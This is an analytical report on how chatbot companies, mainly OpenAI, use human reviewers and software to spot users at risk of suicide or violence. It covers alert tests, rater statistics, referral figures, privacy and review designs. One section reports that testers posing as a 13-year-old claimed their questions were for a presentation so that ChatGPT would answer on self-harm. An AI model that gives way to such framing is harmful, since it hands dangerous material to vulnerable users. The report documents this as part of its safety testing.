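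A human check can reduce accuracy. Suppose software judges 1,000 cases and gets 900 right, and a reviewer then corrects 60 of the 100 mistakes but wrongly overrules 90 of the correct verdicts. That leaves 870 right. The check improves accuracy only if reviewers fix more verdicts than they spoil, which becomes harder as the software gets better.

The Swedish trial does not contradict this, because it compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it and had no group in which AI decided alone. An average loss in accuracy is also not enough to decide whether people should check a machine's work. If the reviewer in the example had corrected 60 missed suicide threats and caused 90 needless second looks, most people would consider the check worthwhile.

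### Language models as raters

Whether reviewers should defer to software depends on how well it judges these conversations. *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2025) tested three models with an exercise designed for counsellors. The models read 24 remarks by a distressed person, each with two possible replies, and rated every reply from −3 to +3. The score is the total distance from suicide experts' average ratings, so lower is better.

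Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 36.7, GPT-4o 45.7 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 54.5, or roughly 0.8 to 1.1 points per reply. Compared with earlier results for people, GPT-4o was about level with counsellors who had a master's degree, and Claude did better than professionals who had just completed training in suicide intervention. All three models rated replies as more appropriate than the experts did. A model with this tendency would pass some bad replies if a company used it to check a chatbot. These models are now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would do.

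Rating a reply is also different from rating a person's danger. The models in the Greek emergency department study did rate urgency, but only in medical cases.

In October 2025, OpenAI published clinician and software ratings of its models' replies on delusion and emotional dependence. The clinicians compared the new version of GPT-5 with GPT-4o, while the software compared it with the previous version of GPT-5.

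| Topic | Clinicians: fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o | Software: acceptable replies, previous and new GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% and 97% |

The clinicians and the software both found an improvement on every topic. But the comparisons used different older models, so the table can't show whether the software was as strict as the clinicians. Determining that would require knowing how often the two agreed on the same replies, which OpenAI's announcement doesn't report.

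### When the experts disagree

The clinicians in OpenAI's evaluation agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of replies. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $A$ with the agreement expected by chance, $A_c$:

$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_c}{1 - A_c}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At 74% agreement, the middle of OpenAI's range, kappa would be 0.48 if clinicians called half of the replies acceptable, because chance alone would produce 50% agreement. If they called 80% acceptable, chance would produce 68% agreement and kappa would be only 0.19. The same percentage can represent moderate agreement or very little, depending on how many replies clinicians call acceptable.

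Disagreement also limits how accurate any rater can appear. Assume that every reply has a correct verdict, and that two clinicians each reach it with probability $q$, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$A = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

With 74% agreement, $q$ is about 0.85. A perfect machine graded against one of these clinicians would score only about 85%, because each of the clinician's mistakes would be counted as the machine's. A machine that was right 90% of the time would score about 78%. Someone comparing that score with a target of 90% might reject a rater that was better than the clinician grading it.

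A panel can raise the limit. Under the same assumptions, the majority verdict of three clinicians would be right 94% of the time. But if a reply is ambiguous, clinicians are likely to make the same mistake, and a larger panel would help much less. A model trained on such panels' verdicts could learn their shared mistakes and score very highly when tested against those verdicts.

We can't apply OpenAI's figures to judgements of a user's risk, because its clinicians only had to judge what was on the page. Reviewers might agree less often about how much risk a user faces in a hard case, since that may depend on things the user never wrote, such as whether there are pills in the house.

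## How review of chatbot conversations has performed in outside tests

OpenAI aims to alert parents within an hour of the prompt, after an employee has reviewed the case, and outsiders can partly check whether it does. Its similar target for adults' trusted contacts covers only the review.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's one-hour target for alerting parents runs from a teenager's first disclosure or from the first message the software flags. If a teenager writes about suicide on Monday and the software first flags a message on Thursday, an alert 40 minutes later meets the target when measured from the flagged message but misses it by about three days when measured from the first disclosure. Testers can only measure from the first disclosure because they don't know which message the software flagged.

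### New accounts, no alerts

Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. It rated the chatbot an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18 (Bonifacic, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, 8 October 2026). Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay, but the parental alerts did much worse.

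Common Sense Media tested what sets off an alert to parents by creating more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history, giving them teenagers' ages and linking each to a parent's account. Testers played four characters: a 14-year-old who asks for a plan to end her life, a 13-year-old who cuts herself, and two older girls with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and testers made explicit disclosures from the first few exchanges. No parent account received an alert within the hour or later.

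OpenAI read a draft of the assessment and replied that parent and teen accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can arrive. It has since added this rule to its help pages. The testers found that some of their accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and they stood by their interpretation.

The reply weakens the test, and how much depends on how many links were old enough. If 12 were, the absence of alerts would mean, with 95% confidence, that at most about 22% of such conversations trigger one. If only three were, that limit would be 63%, too high to be informative. The rule also weakens the product, because a parent who links the accounts after a frightening evening may get no alert that night.

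### Four alerts from months of testing

Common Sense Media also ran its standard mental health prompts on linked accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance which prompts warranted a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a doctor. The table also includes the group's earlier test from November 2025, which Robbie Torney described to Engadget.

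| Test | What the testers wrote | Alerts | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Explicit messages about suicide and self-harm | Some, but not always | 24 to more than 48 hours |
| Before the teen launch, 2026 | 990 prompts on one account, 541 warranting a crisis resource | 2 | 3 hours and 3 days |
| After the teen launch, 2026 | 450 prompts on another account, 251 warranting a crisis resource | 2 | Both within the hour |
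| New accounts, 2026 | Explicit disclosures on more than a dozen accounts | 0 | No alert arrived |

The delays seem to have shortened, and both alerts after the launch met OpenAI's target. But four alerts are too few to show how often the company meets it.

Neither of the later alerts included the time of the conversation, so a parent who opened one in the morning could not tell whether the teenager had written the message ten minutes earlier or the night before. OpenAI also sent no repeat alerts, although the testers kept writing about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders.

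### Why alerts per prompt is not sensitivity

Sensitivity is the share of cases a system detects, so it can't be calculated by dividing the 2 alerts by the 251 prompts (0.8%), which all came from one account. A reviewer would probably treat the prompts as one case or a few. If they count as one case, the system detected one out of one, because the parent did get an alert, but that rate is as uninformative as the 0.8%.

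The 251 prompts also include many that should not have led to an alert. They covered conditions such as psychosis and mania, while OpenAI's alerts cover suicide, self-harm, violence and eating disorders. The psychiatrists judged whether a reply should point to help, and giving a hotline number can be appropriate even when alerting a parent is not.

Common Sense Media concludes that alerts seem to depend on an account's accumulated history, not on the severity of what a teenager writes. That would be a serious flaw, because someone who had used ChatGPT for homework for months could disclose a crisis for the first time without triggering an alert. The evidence fits this explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that more prompts give the software more chances to react.

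If each crisis prompt had an independent 0.8% chance of triggering an alert, whatever the account's history, testers who sent 20 such prompts from each of 12 new accounts would still have a 15% chance of seeing no alerts. The three-hour rule makes that result even more likely. The new accounts also differed from the one that produced the later alerts in being free rather than paid.

The dates also make the history explanation less certain. The assessment dates the suicide alert to 28 August, three days after the second round of testing began. Unless testers had used that account earlier, it had only a few days of history by then.

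A clearer test would hold the same conversation on new accounts and on accounts with months of ordinary homework chats, all linked for several days. Thirty conversations on each kind of account would be a reasonable start. If all 30 on one kind led to an alert, the true share of such conversations that trigger alerts would be at least about 90%, with 95% confidence.

Under either explanation, a teenager's first explicit conversation about suicide may not lead to an alert. Common Sense Media found that some mental health apps designed for teenagers phoned a parent or guardian within 15 minutes of similar disclosures. It accepts that a larger, global product may reasonably work somewhat differently.

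### Detector's miss or reviewer's dismissal?

When no alert arrives, a tester can't tell why. The software may have missed the conversation, the case may still be waiting in a queue, or a reviewer may have read it and decided against an alert. Hiring more reviewers would help only with the queue.

If every flagged case gets a reading, the sensitivity of the whole system is a product:

$$\text{share of true cases that lead to an alert} = \text{detector's sensitivity} \times \text{reviewers' sensitivity}$$

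Here, the reviewers' sensitivity is the share of true cases flagged by the detector that they escalate. An overall sensitivity of 45% could mean that the detector catches half of the true cases and reviewers escalate 90% of those, or that the detector catches 90% and reviewers dismiss half of those. The company would need better software in the first situation and better judgement from reviewers in the second.

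Reviewers may have had good reason to dismiss some of the test cases. The prompts sent from the account used before the launch covered 13 clinical conditions in a few weeks, so someone who read that history might well have suspected that the user was a researcher. The new accounts were more believable because each had one character and one crisis.

A tester could use OpenAI's trusted contacts feature to measure the detector's misses separately from the reviewers'. OpenAI warns users who have a trusted contact whenever a conversation goes to human review, so the tester could count both the warnings and the messages that reach the contact. If 100 staged crises produced 60 warnings and 45 messages, the detector's sensitivity would be 60% and the reviewers' would be 75% (45 of the 60 they saw).

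Each staged crisis in such a test would take reviewers' time away from real ones, so outsiders should keep the test small or arrange it with the company. OpenAI could run larger tests itself by adding invented cases to the review queue, and it could publish the results without revealing anything about users.

### Help that doesn't wait for a reviewer

The chatbot's reply may be the only help available to users without a linked parent or a trusted contact. Common Sense Media compared replies from before and after the teen launch to the same 201 prompts, which psychiatrists had judged to warrant a crisis resource.

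| Reply included | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any of these, or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The share of replies with a hotline fell from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, and from 63% to 3% for depression. The clinicians still judged much of the advice sound, and in some areas better than before. ChatGPT also offered unneeded crisis resources in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

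OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new teen settings may not explain the differences. All the accounts were based in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the group did not calculate how often its raters agreed.

After the launch, the chatbot asked fewer questions in reply to crisis prompts, which could make human review harder. Nearly every reply had previously contained a question, often a safety check such as whether the teenager felt faint, but only 13% did afterwards. Reviewers can't question the user, so they depend on what the chatbot has already asked. Without those questions, a transcript is less likely to show whether the teenager is alone or has taken anything.

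Testers also found that the system could fail to recognise a teenager. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, writing about middle school and giving their age as 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never switched the accounts to the teen version. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that OpenAI has since strengthened its age prediction, which now keeps checking for new signals. Even in the teen version, a teenager can stop the alerts at any time by unlinking the parent's account.

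### Reports from users

A user can also report a harmful reply, which should bring the case to OpenAI without relying on the detector. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested this route in September 2025. Its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and held two conversations with ChatGPT, one about suicide and self-harm and one about eating disorders. In some prompts they said the material was for a presentation, to make ChatGPT more likely to answer.

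They then reported the 20 most harmful replies through OpenAI's form for European users. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* says that they received only one answer in the next two weeks, on the seventh day. That answer did not identify which report it concerned or promise any change to the chatbot.

The test measures only answers to users, so OpenAI may have read reports that it did not answer. Staff may also have treated 20 reports from one account as a single complaint. The result is more than a year old and covers one account, so it can't be used to estimate how often OpenAI ignores reports today. Still, a week is far too long for a child in danger to wait for an answer, and the child could not have known from that answer whether anyone had read the other reports.

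### Two hundred referrals out of how many?

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, a little over two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and no breakdown by country or type of threat. The company also didn't report the number of arrests or the number of conversations the referrals came from.

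Without the number of serious cases investigated, the figure can't show how selective the reviewers were. They would have referred half the cases if they had investigated 400, but one in 1,000 if they had investigated 200,000. The figure also can't show how many dangerous users they missed. An increase next quarter could result from more violence, a better detector, a looser threshold or more users.

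OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news reports as support. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other was about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's justice ministry.

Brazilian authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. Those dates mean he was arrested in June, so the referral was not one of the 200. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over his messages without the chatbot's replies. If it did, the investigators had less context than OpenAI's reviewers are supposed to use.

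Since July, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it closes a teenager's account over violence. Constantin reports that the company is working on a similar alert for temporary suspensions, and that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems fixated on seriously harming someone. These automatic steps could be faster than human review, but they will also need to be checked for errors.

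### Tumbler Ridge: capacity or threshold?

Eight months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI's staff banned the attacker's account but decided not to refer it to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. About a dozen employees debated whether to act, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

A shortage of reviewers is an unlikely explanation, because a dozen people discussed one account, which is far more attention than the ten minutes per case in the staffing estimates. The threshold, which OpenAI has since loosened, is a better explanation.

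British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026, alleging that the company's leaders overruled the safety team's recommendation to contact the police. If this is true, the reviewers recognised the danger, and having more reviewers or training them better would not have changed the leaders' decision.

Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, reports that the lawsuit also claims one phone call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack. This is harder to establish, because police had already visited the home several times over the user's mental health, and had once seized guns there and later returned them. A referral might have led them to look again or added little to what they knew.

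It is also unclear how much of a plan the reviewers could have found. American prosecutors have charged an alleged accomplice. According to their complaint, the accomplice and the attacker exchanged messages about preparing the attack from November 2025 to February 2026. These messages were on Discord and began five months after OpenAI banned the attacker's ChatGPT account. But the province alleges that the attacker used ChatGPT for planning.

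Without the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI's reviewers misread the conversations or correctly applied a poor threshold. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share the history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*), though the company did contact the police after the attack.

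Even a full record of this case would not give an error rate. The case is public because of what the user did later, while users who wrote similar things and harmed nobody remain unknown. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports a more informative request, made in March 2026 by Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. He wanted OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year for possible referral to the RCMP. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told him that reassessments had already begun.

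If OpenAI published the number of verdicts that changed, outsiders could see how much the threshold mattered beyond this one account, but not which of the new verdicts were right. A looser threshold also means that experts must review more borderline cases and police must follow up on more people who would never have hurt anyone. A company that corrects an overly strict threshold can therefore run short of capacity.

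O'Leary wrote that OpenAI has a system to recognise banned users who return, but it missed the attacker's second account. Reviewers can't use a user's earlier history if the software doesn't connect the accounts.

### What companies will have to disclose

Three sets of disclosures are due in 2027, and none is certain to include the figures needed to judge human review:

| Disclosure | Timing | Expected content | Important gap |
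|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Stricter rules from January 2027 | Accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation | Error rate of human reviewers |
| OpenAI's Community Safety Report | Early 2027, then every six months | How OpenAI detects, investigates and responds to violence and other dangers | No list of promised figures |
| California's SB 243 | Yearly from July 2027 | Number of crisis referrals, and procedures for suicidal thoughts | Number of users who needed a referral |

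The EU's strictest rules, which will apply to ChatGPT, require an independent audit at least once a year and let approved researchers request data about serious risks, including those to mental health. Auditors could in principle compare which conversations were flagged, what reviewers decided and how long the conversations waited for review, which would be far more informative than outside tests.

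The law also requires very large platforms to publish how many moderators they have for each official EU language. This requirement doesn't cover very large search engines, so OpenAI may escape it to the extent that the Commission regulates ChatGPT as one. The definition of content moderation may leave another gap, because it centres on illegal material and breaches of a company's rules. Confiding suicidal thoughts is neither, so a company might not count the staff who read such conversations.

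Existing European reports don't establish how well human review of chatbot conversations works. Anthropic's report doesn't give the number of reviewers, and appeals against its decisions measure error no better than appeals on social networks do. OpenAI's report for 2024 mentions regular checks on reviewers' work, but this doesn't show how often reviewers wrongly dismiss someone in danger.

OpenAI's first Community Safety Report will cover July to December 2026, so it could put the 200 referrals in context. The company has promised anonymised examples and "relevant data". Rijo notes that it has not committed to publishing referrals by country, account bans or the error rates of its age prediction. The report could also omit the number of reviewers and the share of parental alerts that arrive within an hour.

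California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, covers "companion chatbots", which it defines partly by their ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. That may well include ChatGPT. Companies will have to report how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data. But the total can rise because more people need help, because the chatbot recognises more of them, or because it gives out hotline numbers needlessly. The law does not require companies to record how often a person read the conversation or how long the user waited.

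## What being read costs the people who confide

Even complete figures on human review would leave out people who stopped confiding in a chatbot because an employee might read what they wrote. People tell a chatbot things they would tell nobody else partly because they expect privacy, and learning that staff may read the conversation weakens that expectation. Review could defeat its own purpose if the people in most danger then say less or move to a service that nobody monitors.

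Even a small loss can matter. In the staffing illustration, 1% of accounts can lead to a notification, and the detector catches 13,500 true cases a week among them. But all 1.5 million users in danger can hear about the review, and if 0.9% of them stopped mentioning suicide, 13,500 people would go quiet. The effects on the two groups differ, because a user who goes quiet loses the chatbot's reply, while an alert may bring help from a person.

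If a fifth of the users in danger stopped writing about it, the measured prevalence would fall from 0.15% to 0.12%, and the company could easily mistake the drop for progress.

### Why people tell a chatbot instead of a person

Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. About half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. They gave these reasons, among others, for turning to AI and not to a person:

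| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Did not want to burden or worry someone | 62% |
| Feared judgement or misunderstanding | 53% |
| Had nobody they trusted to talk to | 40% |
| Could not afford professional help | 31% |
| Feared what might happen if they told a professional | 21% |

Messaging a user's sister burdens her in a way that an employee silently reading the conversation doesn't, and most of these people were trying to avoid burdening someone close to them. The 40% with nobody to talk to may also have nobody to name as a trusted contact. Some fears were practical, such as that of a participant whose husband had Alzheimer's and would have had no carer if the participant had been admitted to hospital.

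The same people wanted chatbots to be open about the limits of privacy. They rated this 4.34 out of 5 for importance, above emotional warmth (3.99). A company that kept quiet about review so that people would go on confiding would therefore go against what its users say they want.

*Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support. Participants shared things because the chats felt private, and some protected that privacy by using temporary chats, a different service or a platform that required no account. A study of 18 people can't show how many others would do the same.

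In *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)*, a survey of more than 1,100 people about a sexual health chatbot, respondents were more comfortable giving it sensitive health information than information that identified them. Removing names before anyone reads a conversation might preserve much of people's willingness to talk. Reviewers could still use those conversations for research, but they couldn't send help to a user they can't identify.

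### Does it matter who is listening?

In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with a question about whether they ever saw or heard things that others didn't. The script was the same whether the questioner was a doctor in the room, a doctor writing by computer or a chatbot. Average willingness to disclose was 4.78 with the doctor in person, 4.23 with the doctor by computer and 3.85 with the chatbot.

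This may not contradict the idea that people open up to machines. The difference between the chatbot and the doctor reached by computer could be due to chance, so some of the reluctance may come from typing instead of talking. The participants were also a general sample, and people who distrust chatbots presumably don't confide in them.

In earlier experiments that Alsaad and colleagues summarise, by contrast, participants who believed they were dealing with a computer were less afraid to disclose things, tried less to manage the impression they gave and showed their emotions more intensely. If these findings hold, telling users that a person may be involved could make them more guarded. The effect might be smaller for review, though, because an employee who may read a transcript later is less intrusive than a person listening now.

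These experiments varied who was asking the questions, not whether an employee might read the answers. OpenAI could test the effect of review directly by randomly assigning users to see either a more prominent or a less prominent notice about it, without misleading either group. Each group would need about 1 million users to give an 80% chance of detecting a one-tenth drop in disclosures, from 0.15% of users to 0.135%. Few outside researchers could recruit that many, but the two groups together would be about 0.2% of ChatGPT's weekly audience.

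### Would those in most danger leave?

Varadarajan and colleagues also asked their participants to rank six replies a chatbot might give someone thinking about suicide. Participants were split on immediately connecting the user to a human, which 22% ranked first and 25% ranked last. The researchers then scored, on a scale from −3 to 3, how strongly each participant preferred crisis resources or a human over further conversation with the chatbot.

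Participants' preference for escalation was weaker at higher levels of risk. It averaged 1.30 among those without suicidal thoughts in the past year, 0.54 among those with such thoughts and 0.07 among those with two or more markers of risk. A score near zero means that the highest-risk group was on average indifferent to escalation, not opposed to it. A preference about an imagined reply also doesn't show that anyone would stop using the service.

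Leaving would be especially dangerous for some people. AI was the only source of support for 16% of participants, or about 33 people, and 70% of them had had suicidal thoughts in the past year.

Crisis lines are a partial comparison, because their counsellors can send emergency services without the caller's agreement. *Public Awareness and Perceptions of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* cites a national survey in which 6% of American adults in serious distress had used the line for themselves, compared with 0.2% of those with no distress. The possibility of a police visit evidently doesn't keep everyone in distress away, but a survey of use doesn't show how many more people would have called if they had been sure no police would come.

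People do fear a police response to a crisis. *Opening the Door Wider to Community Support* describes interviews with social service providers in Chicago, most of whom would call 911 only as a last resort. Many worried that police would use force. In *Racialised experience of detention under the Mental Health Act*, a British study, 13 people who had been through compulsory detention said they feared escalation when police were involved and found officers' unexpected arrivals distressing and embarrassing. Someone with that experience has reason to hide the next crisis, but neither study measured whether such people avoid crisis lines or say less to chatbots.

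### Project Lily

In September 2026, ChatGPT users had a new reason to doubt their privacy. Citing leaked documents, Cox reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026) that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real conversations, sometimes in full, and rate the chatbot's replies. The contractors checked whether a reply answered the question, flattered the user or pretended to have human experiences, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026). They worked separately from the safety teams that look for threats and self-harm.

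The contractors did not see usernames, and OpenAI said it first tried to remove personal information with software called Privacy Filter. The public version looks for eight kinds of information: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web links, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. OpenAI reports that it caught 98% of the personal information in a standard test. If it had a 2% chance of missing each item, independently of the others, about a third of conversations with 20 such items would still contain at least one. OpenAI uses a specially trained version internally, which may do better or worse.

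Even a filter that removed every name from a conversation could leave in the fact that the user is the only midwife on a small island and is having an affair. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, writes that reviewers could also see a summary of the chatbot's memories of the user, which sometimes showed how the person had used the chatbot before and where they might live. OpenAI says the filter is not an anonymisation tool, and acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can get through.

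Users can turn off model training in their settings, but OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says this covers only new conversations. If they later give a reply a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may still use the whole conversation for training. Temporary Chats are exempt. Deleting a conversation may not remove it if OpenAI has already stripped it of identifying details and separated it from the account.

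When Cox's outlet, 404 Media, asked where OpenAI tells users that people may read their chats, the company did not answer. After publication, it pointed to a help page. The current page discloses human access and asks users not to enter sensitive information that they "would not want reviewed or used". This is strange advice from a company that also offers to alert a friend when a user is suicidal. In *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), a response to the newspaper's demand for 20 million conversations, OpenAI had described such data as among the most sensitive in people's digital lives.

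Two days after the report, two users filed a proposed class action. They allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy and let outside companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

Companies other than OpenAI do this too. *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users' Personal Data, Including Selfies* (Shibu, 2025) describes contractors who saw phone numbers and email addresses in conversations with Meta's chatbot. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models, though Constantin reports that this applies only to users who have opted in.

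### Consent to research and consent to rescue

Project Lily was meant to improve the model, not to find people in danger, and the two purposes need different kinds of consent.

| | Reading to improve the model | Reading to respond to danger |
|---|---|---|
| Main beneficiary | The company and future users | The user or a possible victim |
| Must the company know who wrote it? | No | Yes, to send help |
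| Can a ChatGPT user opt out? | Yes | Not from investigations of abuse |
| Could volunteers' conversations serve instead? | Mostly | No |

A company could limit the first kind of reading to users who opt in, since it is hard to see why someone writing about suicide should have to find a setting to stop contractors from reading it. Volunteers may differ from other users, which would make the sample less representative, but software that reports only overall patterns could provide some of the missing information.

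Asking permission in the middle of a crisis is much less practical, since the person may refuse help they would have wanted a week earlier. The trusted contact feature avoids this problem by asking in advance. OpenAI also exempts some business customers' content from human review unless the law requires it, according to its guide for developers, so exemptions are technically possible. A similar exemption for private users would protect their privacy but would leave some threats unread.

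Users who hear that contractors read ChatGPT conversations are unlikely to ask which team the contractors work for. Reading conversations for purposes other than helping people at risk could therefore discourage the disclosures that safety review depends on. OpenAI could check whether such disclosures fell after the story appeared on 14 September, although other events that month could also have affected them.

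European law also treats the two purposes differently. The General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to tell people how their data will be used and who will receive it. Companies may process health data only under certain conditions, such as explicit consent. They may also process it to protect someone's life, but only if the person concerned is unable to consent. Constantin cites a 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court that the duty to inform applies when a company collects the data, whether or not the recipient can identify anyone. Removing usernames would therefore not excuse OpenAI from telling Europeans about contractors.

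### The therapist's bargain

Review can be justified even if users don't welcome it. If an employee read a credible plan to kill someone and ignored it to protect the user's privacy, that decision would be very hard to defend to the victim's family.

Therapists already work under such a rule. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. American states have since adopted different versions, some requiring a warning and others only permitting one. Therapists commonly explain these limits on confidentiality before treatment starts, and people still go to therapy. Nearly half of the participants in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues were in therapy, even though a fifth of the whole sample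 had feared telling a professional. Clear exceptions to confidentiality seem to deter some people without destroying trust.

A therapist can ask questions before deciding whether to break confidentiality, and most of what a patient says has legal protection. *OpenAI is reading your conversations with ChatGPT* (Smith, 2025) reports that Sam Altman said in July 2025 that OpenAI could have to produce therapy-style conversations in a lawsuit. ChatGPT users therefore face exceptions to confidentiality, as a therapist's patients do, but without the same legal protection.

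A duty to act on a known danger also doesn't settle how hard a company must search for one. A therapist learns of a threat because the patient mentions it, while a chatbot company has to scan everyone's conversations to find one. With the weaker detector in the staffing table, 88% of the flags are false, so a flag is a reason to look but hardly knowledge that someone is in danger.

### When an alert does harm

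Suppose a teenager writes that her father hits her and that she wants to die. A reviewer who recognised the danger and alerted the parent linked to her account might make her situation worse. A more accurate detector wouldn't prevent this, because the mistake is in whom the reviewer alerts. The reviewer would have to look for signs of who was safe to tell, which takes longer and means reading more of what she wrote. Leaving the transcript out of the alert would no longer help if her father demanded to see her phone.

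There would be more ordinary false alarms. Among the 1% of accounts that can lead to a notification, the weaker detector flags 13,500 true cases and about 100,000 harmless users a week. The table shows these flags under the two criteria from the signal detection example.

| Reviewers' criterion | Correct alerts per week | Mistaken alerts per week |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 11,400 | 15,800 |
| Most correct verdicts | 6,800 | 2,300 |

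Moving to the halfway criterion adds about three mistaken alerts for each extra correct one. That may be worthwhile if a mistake leads to an awkward conversation with a kind parent, but it is much less so if the parent is violent or the alert goes to the police.

*Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises* cites research linking police involvement in such crises to arrests, injuries and shootings. *Opening the Door Wider to Community Support* reports that, in data from December 2022, 21% of deaths involving police also involved mental illness or a substance use disorder. Most police visits end without a death, and some of these people may have been threatening others, so the figure doesn't give the risk of any one visit. Still, this evidence supports OpenAI's 2025 decision not to refer self-harm cases to the police. Threats against other people are harder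 to handle, because the possible victim has no say in whether the company stays silent.

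## Which review designs miss which failures

A company that lets staff read private conversations still has to decide which ones they read. It can choose users at random, send every flag to a person, have a language model read the flags first, rank the queue by risk, score each account over time, or look for overall patterns without reading individual conversations. Real systems combine several designs, and each design misses different people.

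The calculations below use the weaker detector from the staffing estimates, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. Of 1 billion weekly users, 1.5 million are true cases, and a reviewer spends 10 minutes on each case.

### Random audits and review of every flag

A random audit needs few reviewers, no matter how many people use the service. Because no detector chooses the conversations, reviewers can find dangers that nobody built a detector for. But they read such a small share of conversations that they miss almost everyone in danger.

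Having a person open every flag reaches far more of the true cases. With the weaker detector, this takes 63,000 reviewers, who spend most of their time on false alarms. If they recognise 85% of the true cases they open, they confirm about 1,148,000 and dismiss the other 202,000. They never see the 150,000 people the detector missed. By opening every flag, they may also notice problems no detector looks for, such as signs of an eating disorder in a conversation flagged for violence.

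### A language model as second reader

In tiered review, a language model reads each conversation the detector flags and passes only those that look serious to staff. Stamatis and colleagues report that Ash, a mental health chatbot, has two tiers of software in its live service. A fast model, tuned to miss as little as possible, flags messages, and a slower language model checks them. If the second model confirms the risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources.

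The example below adds human reviewers as a third stage.

| Stage | True cases arriving | Lost | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector catches 90% | 1,500,000 | 150,000 | 1,350,000 |
| Language model passes on 90% | 1,350,000 | 135,000 | 1,215,000 |
| Reviewers confirm 85% | 1,215,000 | 182,000 | 1,033,000 |

Each stage looks respectable on its own, but together they lose 467,000 people, or 31% of the true cases.

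The language model's value depends on how many reviewers the company employs. If the model also dismisses 95% of the false alarms, it cuts the queue from 11.3 million cases a week to 1.7 million, which about 9,500 reviewers could read. They would confirm more than a million true cases, whereas without the model they could open only 15% of the flags and would confirm about 174,000. Dropping the model would increase the number of true cases confirmed only if reviewers could read more than 90% of all flags, which would take about 57,000 people.

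The model would also raise the share of genuine cases in the reviewers' queue from 12% to about 71%. People miss fewer genuine cases when such cases are common, so reviewers might well confirm more than 85% of them. But they might also trust the software too much after two programs have flagged the same conversation.

Companies that moderate other material already filter it heavily. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) compared language models with people at finding material that advertisers avoid, and in one category it reports a recall of 95% for a Google model and 96% for human reviewers. *Filter-And-Refine* (2025) describes a video service whose first stage filtered out 97.5% of the traffic before a more capable model looked at the rest. The system's precision rose by 19%, but precision doesn't measure how many violations were in the videos that the first stage filtered out.

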